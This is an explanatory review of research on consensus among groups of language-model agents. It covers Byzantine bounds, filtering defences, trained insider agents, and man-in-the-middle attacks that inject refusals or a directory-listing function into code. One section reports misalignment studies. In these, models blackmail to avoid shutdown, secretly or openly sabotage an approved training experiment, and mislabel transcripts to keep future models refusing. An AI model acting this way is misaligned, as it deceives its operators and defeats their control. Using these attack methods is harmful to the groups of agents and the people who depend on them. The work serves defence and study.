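*Beyond One Third Byzantine Failures* (2015) classifies faults by sender. It allows *b* ordinary liars and *m* partial liars, whose corrupted messages reach only *d* recipients each, and proves that agreement is possible exactly when *n* > max(2*m* + *d*, 2*d* + *m*, *b*) + 2*b*. Ten agents can therefore withstand four partial liars that each mislead one recipient, if there are no ordinary liars, but only three ordinary liars. The recipients can't distinguish those four partial liars from an attacker who alters one outgoing link at each of four agents.

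Signatures make most of this unnecessary because recipients can detect an altered message and treat it as missing. In the two-message attack, D would reject the altered relay, keep the entry that came directly from A, and arrive at 10:00 like everyone else. Lamport and colleagues show that their signed method still works despite line failures, as long as the honest participants can reach one another through honest intermediaries.

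Dwork and colleagues' partial synchrony model lets the network lose or delay messages until some unknown moment, but its limit of *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 still counts only participants. The agents may fail to decide before the network recovers, but no two honest agents ever decide differently. A group that signs its messages can therefore reserve all of *f* for insiders, while in an unsigned system *f* must cover both insiders and channel attackers. With signatures, B may still miss the meeting if an attacker blocks its messages, but it will not accept a false time.

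### Three filters for groups of language models

The protocols described so far ensure that honest agents agree on what each of them sent. Groups of language models usually need more than this because they revise their answers over several rounds. Researchers have adapted or built three filters for this setting.

The oldest is W-MSR (Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced), which comes from work on networks of simple machines. In each round, an agent discards the *F* highest of its neighbours' values above its own and the *F* lowest of those below, where *F* is the assumed maximum number of liars among its neighbours. If there are fewer than *F* values on either side, it discards all the values on that side. It then moves to a weighted average of its own value and those that remain. With *F* = 1, an agent at 10 that receives 9, 11, 12 and 50 discards 9 and 50 and, with equal weights, moves to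 11. If no more than *F* neighbours lie, any false value that remains is between two honest values, so a liar cannot drag the group outside the honest range, but can still influence the result by sending 12 instead of 50.

The network must also be well connected. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) uses a simpler filter from the same family, which drops the *f* highest and *f* lowest values. Its condition is that, whichever agents are the liars (up to *f*) and whichever two separate groups are picked from the rest, at least one of the groups has an agent that hears from at least *f* + 1 truthful agents outside that group. Otherwise, each group may discard the other's values as extreme, so that the two never converge. Both filters need values that have an order, such as meeting times, so they cannot be applied to the options in a multiple-choice question.

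CP-WBFT weights answers by confidence instead. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents two versions. In one, each agent states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. In the other, a small classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones estimates confidence from the model's internal activations. In both, an agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

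With six of seven agents faulty and all seven connected, the version that reads activations raised average accuracy from 14% to 100% on ten school-level maths questions. Zheng and colleagues say LLM agents often exceed the classical limit of one third faulty agents. But that limit applies to the worst possible liar, and their faulty agents were weaker models answering questions chosen because weaker models tend to get them wrong. Reading activations also requires access to every agent's model, which would not be available for a stranger's agent on another company's server.

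A liar can claim to be certain, so *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proposes Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which the receiver scores the answers. Each agent's own model scores its answer and every answer it receives between 0 and 1. The agent drops up to *F* of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own. It then prompts its model to revise its answer in light of the rest. For seven agents over six rounds, this takes 91 model calls.

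SAC requires a network where, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with *F* + 1 neighbours outside that group. Good answers can then still spread after every agent drops *F* of its neighbours.

Lee and colleagues tested both methods against an adversary that repeated a weaker model's answers and always claimed full confidence. With one adversary among seven fully connected agents, average accuracy on 30 commonsense questions fell from 69% to 14% under CP-WBFT and stayed at about 70% under SAC. In a harder test, four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol faced three adversaries on problems from a mathematics competition. Over six rounds, the four Sol agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 10% under CP-WBFT and to 93% under SAC.

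Three liars among seven is more than the classical limit allows. The method still worked here because an agent can check a maths answer by working through the problem instead of relying on a majority. No agent could check D's calendar that way. The guarantee that Lee and colleagues prove is also about scores. Any answer a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from any reliable agent. But a wrong answer with a convincing argument can score well, and an overconfident agent may drop correct answers and stay wrong. Lee and colleagues' adversary also never adapted its arguments to its audience. Ju and colleagues tested all three filters against an insider trained to persuade, and it still did considerable damage under each.

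An attacker on the channel can also exploit these filters, because they work on messages as they arrive. If the attacker alters more than *F* of the messages sent to one agent, the guarantees of W-MSR and SAC no longer cover that agent. In the version of CP-WBFT where agents state their confidence, raising one confidence score in transit may be enough to exploit the filter.

### How language models depart from the theory

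In the classical theory, honest participants correctly follow a fixed algorithm, whatever messages they receive. A language model that has only been told to reach agreement has no such algorithm, and it often fails even when nobody is working against it.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random whole number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to agree on one of those numbers. In every round, each agent sent all the others a number and a short justification. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another, and an ordinary program could finish after one exchange by having every agent adopt the lowest number. Without an adversary, the groups succeeded in 41.6% of 600 runs. The success rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of sixteen.

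The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, compared with 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-14B succeeded 75.4% of the time when the prompt didn't mention possible adversaries and 59.1% when it did, although there were no adversaries in either case. Warning agents about adversaries can therefore cause some of the same harm as an insider.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four adversaries to eight honest agents. Even one adversary sharply reduced the success rate, although one among nine agents is well within the classical limit. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a corrupted number. The voting rule partly explains this, since with four adversaries among twelve agents, all eight honest agents have to vote to stop. These adversaries were weaker than the theory allows for because they could not tell different agents different things,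 forge names or drop messages.

Ordinary code around the models can help a great deal. Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with fifteen honest agents on a small Llama model, while some adversaries pushed towards 0 and others towards 50. With two adversaries, seven agents in total are enough in theory, yet the groups agreed in only zero to eight of ten trials, depending on how much randomness the model's sampling allowed. When a filter removed extreme values before they reached the models, the groups agreed in all ten trials at every sampling setting. The filter also worked when it was set for six adversaries and there were four, two or none. On a sparser network it added little, because the honest majority already agreed most of the time.

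These conditions favoured the filter. The adversaries did not know about it, and they proposed the extreme values it removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an adversary proposing values inside the honest range could evade it. They also counted agreement on any number as a success for the defence, even if an adversary had led the whole group to 49. Both studies used small models, and stronger ones may well agree more reliably.

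A better model could still be persuaded. The classical theory leaves out persuasion, and its bounds assume that *f* is fixed. In a group of four that can withstand one liar, an insider who convinces one of the three honest agents has in effect raised *f* from one to two. The convinced agent will then argue the insider's case sincerely and under its own name. To prevent this, designers can have ordinary code handle the exchange, the relaying and the vote, and have each model commit to its answer before it reads anyone else's. This suits the meeting, where each agent's calendar is a matter of fact, but it defeats the purpose of a debate, in which agents exchange arguments so that they can change their minds.

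The value of *n* may be no more certain. Yang and colleagues say that a claim about what fraction of malicious agents a system can tolerate is incomplete unless the system defines who counts as a member. If agents can register freely or copy themselves, an attacker with one agent may soon have ten. Agents that share a model or a source may also make the same mistake together, so ten matching answers can provide little more evidence than one.

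Even when *n* and *f* are certain, a protocol that works perfectly only ensures that everyone holds the same value. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless data, and that their solution merely makes all the processors use the same data. For a missile defence system, they recommend several radars as well as several processors. D is the meeting agents' only source for D's calendar. If D tells everyone "16", the honest agents agree on what D said, every condition of the theorem holds, and the meeting moves to 16:00. To catch the lie, the group would need a second agent that can read D's calendar.

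## Experiments with a compromised participant

D's lie about its calendar was bound to work because no other agent could check it. An insider has a harder job when the honest agents can work out the answer themselves, since it has to persuade them to abandon their own conclusions. Researchers at Tulane University have tested this, first with a game about positions on a line and then with exam questions.

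### What the insider is trying to maximise

Both Tulane papers give the insider only an ordinary member's powers, so it can affect the others only through the messages it sends and the decisions it declares. Sun and colleagues turn this into a problem that a learning program can solve. The insider picks its actions to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹rᵀ₋₁

where *T* is the maximum number of rounds, *r* is the reward in each round, and γ, which is at most 1, can make later rewards count for less.

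In the line game, the honest agents succeed when they all stand at the same position. Δ is the largest distance between any two of them, so it is 7 when they stand at 4, 7 and 11. A simple reward for the insider is 1 for every round in which Δ is above zero, so it gains from delay even if the honest agents eventually agree. Δ does not include the insider's own position. An insider that stays at 20 for the whole game achieves nothing if the other three meet at 7, so any damage in these experiments is a change in what the honest agents did.

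### Ten groups of GPT-4o agents

In Sun and colleagues' version, three honest agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o started at random positions between 0 and 20 and had ten rounds to meet. Each agent's prompt gave it a personality. Stubborn agents preferred to stay where they were, suggestible ones preferred to move towards others, and neutral ones weighed both. This gave ten possible groups, each run 50 times under each condition. In the control condition, an extra neutral agent took the insider's place.

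The honest agents reached consensus in 95% of games without an insider. That fell to 86% when the insider only had hidden instructions to prevent agreement, and to 83% when it had learned by trial and error which positions to propose. The trained insider barely used language, since it only chose a position to insert into a ready-made message. When it did not know the personalities in advance, it could identify them all after watching one game, and consensus was then 84%.

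These averages hide large differences between groups.

| Honest agents | No insider | Prompted insider | Trained insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stubborn, 1 suggestible | 96% | 92% | 70% |
| 1 of each | 96% | 98% | 82% |
| 3 suggestible | 96% | 72% | 82% |
| 2 stubborn, 1 neutral | 82% | 92% | 96% |
| All ten groups | 95% | 86% | 83% |

The trained insider did more harm than the prompted one in five of the ten groups and less in the other five. With 500 games per condition, chance could easily produce the three-point gap between their averages, but not the nine-point drop from the control. The group with two stubborn agents and a neutral one even reached agreement more often when an insider was present. With only 50 games, some of that increase may be chance, but an agent that firmly proposes one position may also give an undecided group something to agree on.

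### An insider that rehearses

Ju and colleagues let the insider write its own messages. Their honest agents ran Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open-weight model, and the insider ran an even smaller one. Before the test, the insider practised against a simulation of the group built from transcripts of earlier sessions.

In the line game, this trained insider cut the consensus rate from 45.8% to 14.0%. An insider that declared a random position every round cut it to 30.4%, and one with only a hidden prompt cut it to 32.4%, so hidden instructions did no more harm than random positions. About half of the trained insider's effect could come from the presence of a member that never settles, and the other half from what it had learned. Even without an insider, the honest agents failed to reach consensus in more than half of the games, much like the agents in Berdoz and colleagues' game.

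The second test was a debate on 400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult exam questions in many subjects. Three honest agents and the insider exchanged short arguments for three rounds, and then the honest agents chose the final answer by majority vote. For each question, the insider had to argue for a randomly assigned wrong option.

Without an insider, the honest agents' final answers were right 68.9% of the time. With the trained insider, this fell to 25.4%. The same model, prompted with the same hidden goal but not trained, reduced accuracy only to 61.0%, so a test that uses only a prompted insider can badly underestimate the threat. The strongest persuader from earlier research, which was trained to change a single listener's mind, reduced accuracy to 42.8%.

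In one debate, the question was what Python returns for the sum of the list [1, 2, 3, 4]. An honest agent correctly answered 10. The insider then asserted that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 12, and the honest agent agreed and changed its answer, although another honest agent was still defending 10. Agents evidently do not always check claims that they are able to check.

The set-up made the insider's job easier in two ways. The honest agents had to keep their arguments to one to three sentences, which left little room to work through a problem. Also, one of the three honest agents had a prompt that called it "EXTREMELY SUGGESTIBLE" and told it to prefer the answers others argued for. That agent can't account for the whole result, because even if it had been wrong on every question, the two neutral agents would have averaged only 38% accuracy.

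A monitoring model that read each finished debate identified the trained insider in 13.0% of attacked debates and flagged an agent as the insider in 20.5% of debates that had none.

To prepare, Ju and colleagues' insider needed about 3,000 recorded debates and nearly 3,000 live ones against the real agents. A long-standing member might gather that much, but a newly hijacked agent probably could not, unless its attacker already had the group's logs. The insider also knew the honest agents' system prompts, but this mattered less. When Ju and colleagues tried two rewordings of the rules in those prompts without retraining the insider, accuracy under attack rose only to 27.6% and 28.9%.

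The training also carried over to new subjects. On four other sets of questions, the insider lowered accuracy by 38 to 53 percentage points. On medical licensing questions, for example, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 33.7%.

Results varied more when the honest agents ran other models. In the line game, the insider did more harm than the others tested when it faced four of the six other models. Consensus fell from 95.5% to 20.7% in groups running Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 94.1% to 75.3% in groups running Gemma-3-12B, and an insider without the trial-and-error training did as much harm to the Gemma groups. Both models had coordinated almost perfectly without an insider, so a group's record under those conditions is a poor guide to how it will cope with one.

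Adding honest agents or allowing more rounds did not solve the problem either. With eight honest agents, one insider and 50 rounds, the consensus rate was 38.4%, compared with 55.4% without the insider.

### Which defences helped

Ju and colleagues then tested the three filters, W-MSR, SAC and CP-WBFT, which control what messages an honest agent reads. They also tried adversarial training, which changes the honest agents' model instead.

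| Defence | Consensus without insider | Consensus with insider | Debate accuracy without insider | Debate accuracy with insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 14.0% | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| W-MSR | – | 23.3% | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| SAC | 25.1% | 13.7% | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| CP-WBFT | 71.5% | 13.8% | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| Adversarial training | – | – | 71.3% | 68.8% |

The results for CP-WBFT show why a defence needs testing against a capable adversary. In the line game, it raised consensus from 45.8% to 71.5% when all agents were honest, but made no difference when the trained insider was present. SAC made honest agents agree less often even when no insider was present.

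W-MSR was the best of the filters. Because answer options have no numerical order, Ju and colleagues adapted it for the debate so that each honest agent ignores the dissenting answer with the least support. This should remove the insider's argument when all the honest agents agree. If they are split, the insider's answer may have as much support as an honest one, and the filter then has no basis for choosing which to drop. Split groups are also likely to be the easiest to persuade.

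SAC did much worse here than in Lee and colleagues' own test, where the honest agents ran a much stronger model and the adversaries did not try to persuade them. Ju and colleagues' insider had learned to make wrong answers convincing, which directly attacks a filter that relies on a model's judgement of each answer. All three filters were adapted from the original protocols, so these results do not refute those protocols' guarantees.

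For adversarial training, Ju and colleagues collected situations in which the insider had pressured an honest agent. They had the agent's model write several replies to each one, then trained it to prefer replies that gave the answer the agent had given in a debate without the insider. The training did not use the correct answers. The retrained agents scored 68.8% under attack, almost the same as ordinary agents with no insider. They also scored 68.1% against the earlier persuader, which was not used in training.

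This is the most promising result of the set, but it requires retraining every honest agent, which is impossible for a stranger's agent and often for a commercial model. An agent that ignored all other agents would also resist an insider. Accuracy without an insider did not fall, so the training did no obvious harm, but accuracy alone doesn't establish whether an agent would still accept a correct objection from a minority.

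Ju and colleagues did not retrain their insider against any of the defences, including this one. Security researchers usually expect an attacker to adapt once it knows the defence, so 68.8% may be optimistic. Ju and colleagues also tested only one insider at a time. They leave coordinated insiders to later work, along with groups that have a judge, groups that mix models, and agents with tools.

### The insider's place in the network

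In most of these experiments, every agent could receive messages from every other agent. Ju and colleagues also placed the insider in six networks with five honest agents, using the line game with a limit of 20 rounds.

| Network and insider's place | Honest agents it reaches directly | Consensus without insider | Consensus with insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5 | 38.4% | 17.7% |
| Centre of a star | 5 | 24.1% | 1.8% |
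| Ring | 2 | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| Middle of a chain | 2 | 12.9% | 2.5% |
| End of a chain | 1 | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Outer point of a star | 1 | 80.4% | 88.1% |

The insider almost eliminated consensus when it was at the centre of a star network, where the honest agents could communicate only through it, as they would through a manager that assigns work and collects answers. When the insider was at an outer point, it could reach the other agents only through the central agent, which was honest and stubborn, and consensus rose slightly.

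Ju and colleagues conclude that the insider needs direct access to the agents it wants to influence. The results from the two star networks support this, but those from the other networks are harder to interpret. In the ring, the insider reduced consensus by only nine points, but consensus was already so low that this was most of it. With the insider at the end of the chain, honest agents almost never agreed anyway. The insider was also trained only in a complete network, so one trained for its actual position might do better. For a defender, the practical lesson is to protect the central role first, because a compromised manager is a different threat from a compromised worker, even if both run the same model.

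### Insiders in groups that use tools

In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that includes tool use, which debates and line games leave out. It covers five fields, including law, finance and healthcare, each with a team of four agents that have different roles and tools. To create an insider, they added hostile instructions to an agent's system prompt and, for some attacks, gave it a harmful tool. The attacker knows the agents' roles and tools but not the models' internals.

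The experiments used ten models, from GPT-4 to small open-weight ones, all now well behind the best models. The table covers three ways of organising a team in Microsoft's AutoGen framework and gives the average success rate across the ten models.

| Attack | What counts as success | Lead agent assigns work | Fixed turns | Agents hand over to each other | Range across models and teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
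| One agent returns false results, nonsense or nothing | Misleading output or a failed task | 44% | 47% | 47% | 20–70% |
| Two agents contradict each other | Harmful output or a failed task | 10% | 23% | 14% | 4–32% |
| Two agents collude | Both carry out their part of the harm | 4% | 13% | 3% | 0–34% |

The success criteria differ between rows, so the rows can't be used to rank the attacks. Collusion looks weak partly because it counts as a success only if both agents act. At least one agent acted in 10% to 48% of cases, and that could be enough to cause real damage.

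The high rates in the first row may also overstate the insider's effect, because a failed task counts as a success for the attacker and some tasks may have failed for other reasons. Even without an attack, the teams called on average between 17% and 79% of the tools that their tasks required, depending on the model and the organisation. A language model did much of the grading, and it matched human labels better for colluding agents (an F1 score of 90%, where 100% is perfect) than for contradictory ones (75%).

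Kavathekar and colleagues also tested an insider that could only persuade. It failed with every model, in every line of work and every type of team, and they suggest that current agents are fairly resistant to persuasion alone. Ju and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, but Kavathekar and colleagues prompted their insider without training it, and Ju and colleagues' untrained insider was weak too. The difference in tasks probably also matters. In a debate, each agent has to reconsider its answer in every round, while an agent with its own job and tools can often continue regardless of what a colleague says.

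### Insiders that no attacker created

In all these experiments, someone gave the insider its hostile aim. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" for an agent whose harmful aims come from its own training, with no outside adversary. The survey's definition covers only agents that behave well in tests, so it follows that no test before deployment can detect them, as the survey concludes. In simulations, researchers have caught models acting against their operators.

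The best-known example is a study of "agentic misalignment" that Anthropic published in 2025. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its findings that leading models took harmful actions in invented scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. In some scenarios, a model blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Each scenario put one agent among simulated people, so the study can't show how much harm such an agent would do to a group of other agents. The results do suggest that an operator could install an insider even if no one has attacked the system.

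Anthropic later investigated the cause. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly blame a gap in the Claude 4 models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and hardly covered agents using tools. They argue that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on patterns from its earlier training on text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI.

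Their first remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios resembling the test, paired with responses in which the model behaved well. This only reduced the average rate of harmful behaviour across three tests from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the values behind the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well and improved behaviour more broadly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in very different situations. An agent's good score on a test that resembles its training data is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to admit to a group.

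The same problem affects attempts to repeat the 2025 study. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a small replication of the blackmail and espionage scenarios, with no harmful actions in 48 attempts. Even at face value, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The paper calls for harder, less widely known scenarios. Models may also behave well because they recognise a test. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising an evaluation, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%.

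Lynch and colleagues also found new failures in models that were current in the summer of 2026. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objected to a training experiment, but its managers had decided to go ahead. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs. In 11 of them it did so secretly, while presenting the work as legitimate. Eleven other models together interfered secretly in only one of 220 runs, but many of them interfered openly, blocking or changing the experiment without permission and then telling the team.

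The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures and refined this one against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini said it might be in a test. The results therefore show that a capable model can become a secretive insider without hostile instructions, but they don't measure how often this would happen in normal use.

In another experiment, on agents that check other agents' work, Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told in the prompt that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When told instead that the "compliant" label would be used to discourage behaviour, it mislabelled the same transcripts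 16.7% of the time.

Clearer instructions cut the first figure to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a label. Models from other companies made far fewer errors in the original test, between about 1% and 14%. But the transcripts concerned surveillance and the welfare of AI systems, topics Lynch and colleagues chose because Claude models tend to show concern about them.

They warn that the two failures could occur together, with one agent sabotaging a project and the agent reviewing its work covering up the sabotage because it shares the objection. This could happen even if nobody had compromised either agent and the two never communicated. A reviewer added to guard against a single insider would then be a second insider.

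## Experiments with an attacker who rewrites messages

An attacker who rewrites messages on the channel can make its words appear to come from an honest agent. It can therefore avoid much of the work done by the trained insider in Ju and colleagues' debates, which needed thousands of rehearsals to argue well under its own name. A study by He and colleagues measured how much harm a channel attacker can do. Later studies repeated the test on other models and confirmed only part of the result.

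### One round of the attack

He et al. call their attack Agent-in-the-Middle. The attacker can access only the messages sent to one victim agent, and it uses a language model outside the group to write false versions of them.

Suppose agents A, B and C form a chain and have to answer a biology question about what cells do with the energy that electrons give up. A sends B a message correctly explaining that the energy goes into making ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel. The attacker wants to stop the group from answering any questions, so it intercepts the message and replaces it with a notice that the question is risky and B should not help with it. B can't check the notice against the question, which only A received. B declines and tells C why, and C gives the user a refusal as the group's final answer.

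In groups that talk for longer, the attacker adjusts its message at each exchange. Its model takes the previous false instruction, the newly intercepted messages and the goal, evaluates how well the instruction worked, and writes a new one. The attacker never sees what B sends, so it has to infer B's reaction from the other agents' replies.

B is honest throughout, and its message to C is genuine, so if B signed it, the signature would verify. Someone who reads only what each agent sends would see A doing sound work and B abandoning the task, and would probably conclude that B was an insider. They would have to compare what A sent with what B received to find the real cause.

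### Four topologies and two goals

He and colleagues built their groups with two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, and by default ran every agent, including the attacker's, on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chain and the complete network had three agents each. The tree had two parents with two children each. Each pair of children discussed the task and reported to their parent, and the two parents then decided on the answer. A fourth kind of group had four agents with random links that changed for every task. The victim was one of the children in the tree and the second agent in the other groups.

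The attacker tried to make the group either do something specific or refuse to help. On multiple-choice questions in biology and physics, the specific behavior was to move the answer four letters along, so that A became E. On programming tasks from two standard collections, HumanEval and MBPP, it was to add a function that lists the files and folders in the computer's user directory.

Across both frameworks, the attacker caused the specific behaviour in 40.7% to 98.5% of tasks and a refusal in 63.8% to 99.3%. The table gives the success rates for AutoGen.

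| Goal and task | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted answer, biology | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Shifted answer, physics | 87.6% | 45.4% | 50.9% | 40.8% |
| Added function, HumanEval | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
| Added function, MBPP | 96.9% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 76.8% |
| Refusal, biology | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 89.2% |
| Refusal, physics | 90.1% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 70.8% |
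| Refusal, HumanEval | 86.5% | 83.9% | 87.3% | 84.9% |
| Refusal, MBPP | 85.9% | 74.1% | 87.8% | 65.8% |

On the exam questions, the shifted answer succeeded about twice as often in the chain as in the tree. In the chain, C learns about the question only through B, and B learns about it only through the attacker. In the tree, the attacker reaches only one of four children. That child's sibling still reads genuine messages, and the other branch works undisturbed. Once the children have reported to their parent, the attacker has no further influence.

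The tree gave much less protection on the programming tasks. He and colleagues suggest this is because the added function leaves the solution working, so the other agents can accept it without changing their own conclusions. A changed answer contradicts what they have worked out and gives them a reason to object.

The exam success rates can't be compared directly with the drop in accuracy in Ju and colleagues' debates, where the insider had to argue for a wrong option. The exam test measures obedience to an odd instruction more than belief in a false claim. A group that replies F when the right answer is B may have solved the question correctly and then followed a strange rule about how to write the answer down. The questions also have only four options, A to D, so a shifted answer is always a letter that isn't on the list, and one line of code could reject it.

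### The victim's place in the group

The success rates also depend on which agent the attacker targets. In AutoGen's complete network, agents speak in a fixed order, and a separate model then draws the final answer from the discussion. When the attacker targeted the third speaker instead of the second, success on the biology questions rose from 43.9% to 95.3%. In the tree, targeting a parent instead of a child raised the success rate from 40.7% to 67.4%. The tree therefore seemed more resistant partly because the attacker had targeted a child. Camel's results are less clear because He and colleagues report 48.7% for the tree and 68.2% for the complete network in one table, but swap the two numbers in another.

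False messages were also more effective when they sounded more authoritative. In AutoGen's complete network, the most authoritative version of the attack, which the main experiments used, shifted the answer on 43.9% of the biology questions, compared with 13.6% for a mildly worded version. The attack succeeded more often when the attacker used a stronger model and less often when the group used one.

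He et al. also attacked MetaGPT and ChatDev, two existing systems that imitate a software company. MetaGPT passes work from a product manager to an architect, a project manager and then an engineer. The extra function ended up in the final code in 75.7% to 100% of tasks, whichever of the four was the victim. In ChatDev, the attack never worked when the victim was the chief executive or the chief product officer. It succeeded in 45% to 56% of tasks when the victim was the chief technology officer, and in 60% to 69% when it was the programmer.

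ChatDev divides the work into phases and restricts what the agents may discuss and produce in each. In the first phase, for example, they may discuss only what kind of product to make, so they cannot pass on an instruction about code. MetaGPT does not monitor or correct what its agents pass on. Rules like ChatDev's are an easy way to protect a system with fixed stages, though He and colleagues point out that such rules would not suit an open debate. The zeros also apply to only one goal, and an attacker who wanted the company to build the wrong product might do best by targeting the two executives.

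The attacker in this threat model does not know how the group is organised, so it could not reliably choose the best victim. If it had picked one of the four ChatDev roles at random, it would have succeeded on about 28% of the HumanEval tasks.

### An attacker who holds several links

*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem more generally. The attacker controls some of the links between agents and can intercept a message *m* on any of them, change it to *m′* and deliver *m′* to the intended recipient. It can do this over many rounds, but it cannot directly alter any agent's internal state.

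Let Φ be a score for how well the group does its task. The attacker tries to maximise

ΔΦ = Φ(without tampering) − Φ(with tampering)

on the condition that *f*(*m′*) = 0 for every altered message. Here *f* is a checker that returns 1 when it rejects a message. In the experiments, the checker was a language model that judged whether a message suited its sender, concerned the task and looked malicious.

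Agent-in-the-Middle is the special case in which the attacker controls every link into one agent. The general definition also covers an attacker who controls one link into each of several agents. Such an attacker can exceed the limits of the agreement theorems without compromising any agent.

Yan and colleagues trained an attacker for this problem. It reached its goal in 72% to 95% of trials, depending on the task and topology, and mostly evaded the checker. These rates aren't comparable with those for Agent-in-the-Middle because this attacker set its own goals, while the Agent-in-the-Middle researchers fixed the goal in advance.

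Yan and colleagues also ran Agent-in-the-Middle on groups of agents that used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. When the goal was a specific behaviour, the attack succeeded in 48% to 82% of trials. Of the three topologies they tested, the chain was the most vulnerable and the tree, a hierarchy of parents and children, was the least vulnerable, each on five of the six sets of tasks. The ranking of chains and trees therefore stayed mostly the same when the model changed.

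### Repeating the attack in 2026

Two studies complicate that ranking. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the attack from its published description because the original code was not public. It ran the attack on AutoGen and Camel groups that used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model Google released that year. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar attack on groups of eight agents running the older GPT-4o-mini. Its attacker tried to steer the group to an ordinary wrong answer instead of a letter outside the list.

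The table compares success rates on exam questions. For the first two studies it uses the biology questions.

| Study and set-up | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, AutoGen, GPT-4o | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Yan and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B | 71.5% | 47.6% | 57.8% | – |
| Lun and colleagues, AutoGen, Gemma 4 31B | 20.1% | 57.9% | 83.7% | 78.2% |
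| Lun and colleagues, Camel, Gemma 4 31B | 89.8% | 1.4% | 26.6% | 3.1% |
| Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 20.9% | 13.4% | – | 14.4% |

In Lun and colleagues' tests, the chain was the safest topology under AutoGen and by far the most vulnerable under Camel, with the same model, questions and attack. They conclude that topology does not predict robustness. Because they had to rebuild the attack, they treat the attack success rates they measured without a defence as only indicative. Still, a designer who chose a tree over a chain for safety would be relying on a pattern that can reverse under a different framework.

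The results on code were more consistent, at least for AutoGen, where Lun and colleagues got the extra function into the output of every programming task in all four topologies. With MetaGPT running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded on 90% of the HumanEval tasks and all of the MBPP tasks. In Camel groups, the rate was 16% to 59%, and in Camel's chain, adding the function succeeded less often than shifting the answer. None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026.

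The rates in Shi and colleagues' study may be low because every agent received the question and answered it once before reading any messages. In the original chain, only the first agent received the question. An agent that knows the task can notice when a message doesn't fit it, so giving every agent the original question looks like an easy safeguard. The studies differ in too many other ways to show how much it helps.

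Shi and colleagues also tested a defence that uses a small neural network, trained on ordinary conversations between agents, to flag messages likely to push the group away from its normal pattern. When the network flags a message that an attacker altered in transit, the system discards the message and asks the sender to write it again. This cut the attack's success rate to zero in all four topologies they tested.

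Asking the sender to repeat a message makes sense when the sender is honest, because expelling it would remove a good member from the group. But an attacker who still controls the link could alter the second message too, and if the sender is an insider, the request gives it another chance to lie. The defender therefore needs to know whether the problem arose at the sender or on the link, and can't tell that from an unusual message alone.

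### Where an attacker could reach the messages

All these experiments start with a message the attacker has already altered. The success rates therefore don't reflect how difficult it would be to alter a message, which depends on where the agents run.

Often all the agents run inside one program. Microsoft's *Agent Runtime Environments* describes AutoGen's standalone runtime, which keeps every agent in a single process. Yan and colleagues note that AutoGen and MetaGPT mostly pass messages through function calls or between processes. Within a single process, a message from agent A to agent B is a value in memory. An intruder who can change that value can usually change the agents' prompts and outputs too, and so controls the whole group. An attacker who can rewrite only B's incoming messages is therefore unrealistic in a single-process system.

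Interception becomes more plausible when agents run in separate places. Microsoft's *Distributed Agent Runtime* documents an experimental version of AutoGen in which a central host service connects the programs that run the agents and delivers their messages. Encrypted connections would keep out an eavesdropper on the network, but someone who controlled the host could rewrite messages to any agent. Lun and colleagues place their attacker in a similar position, inside a gateway or message broker that the agents' owners chose to use and that has to decrypt the traffic to work.

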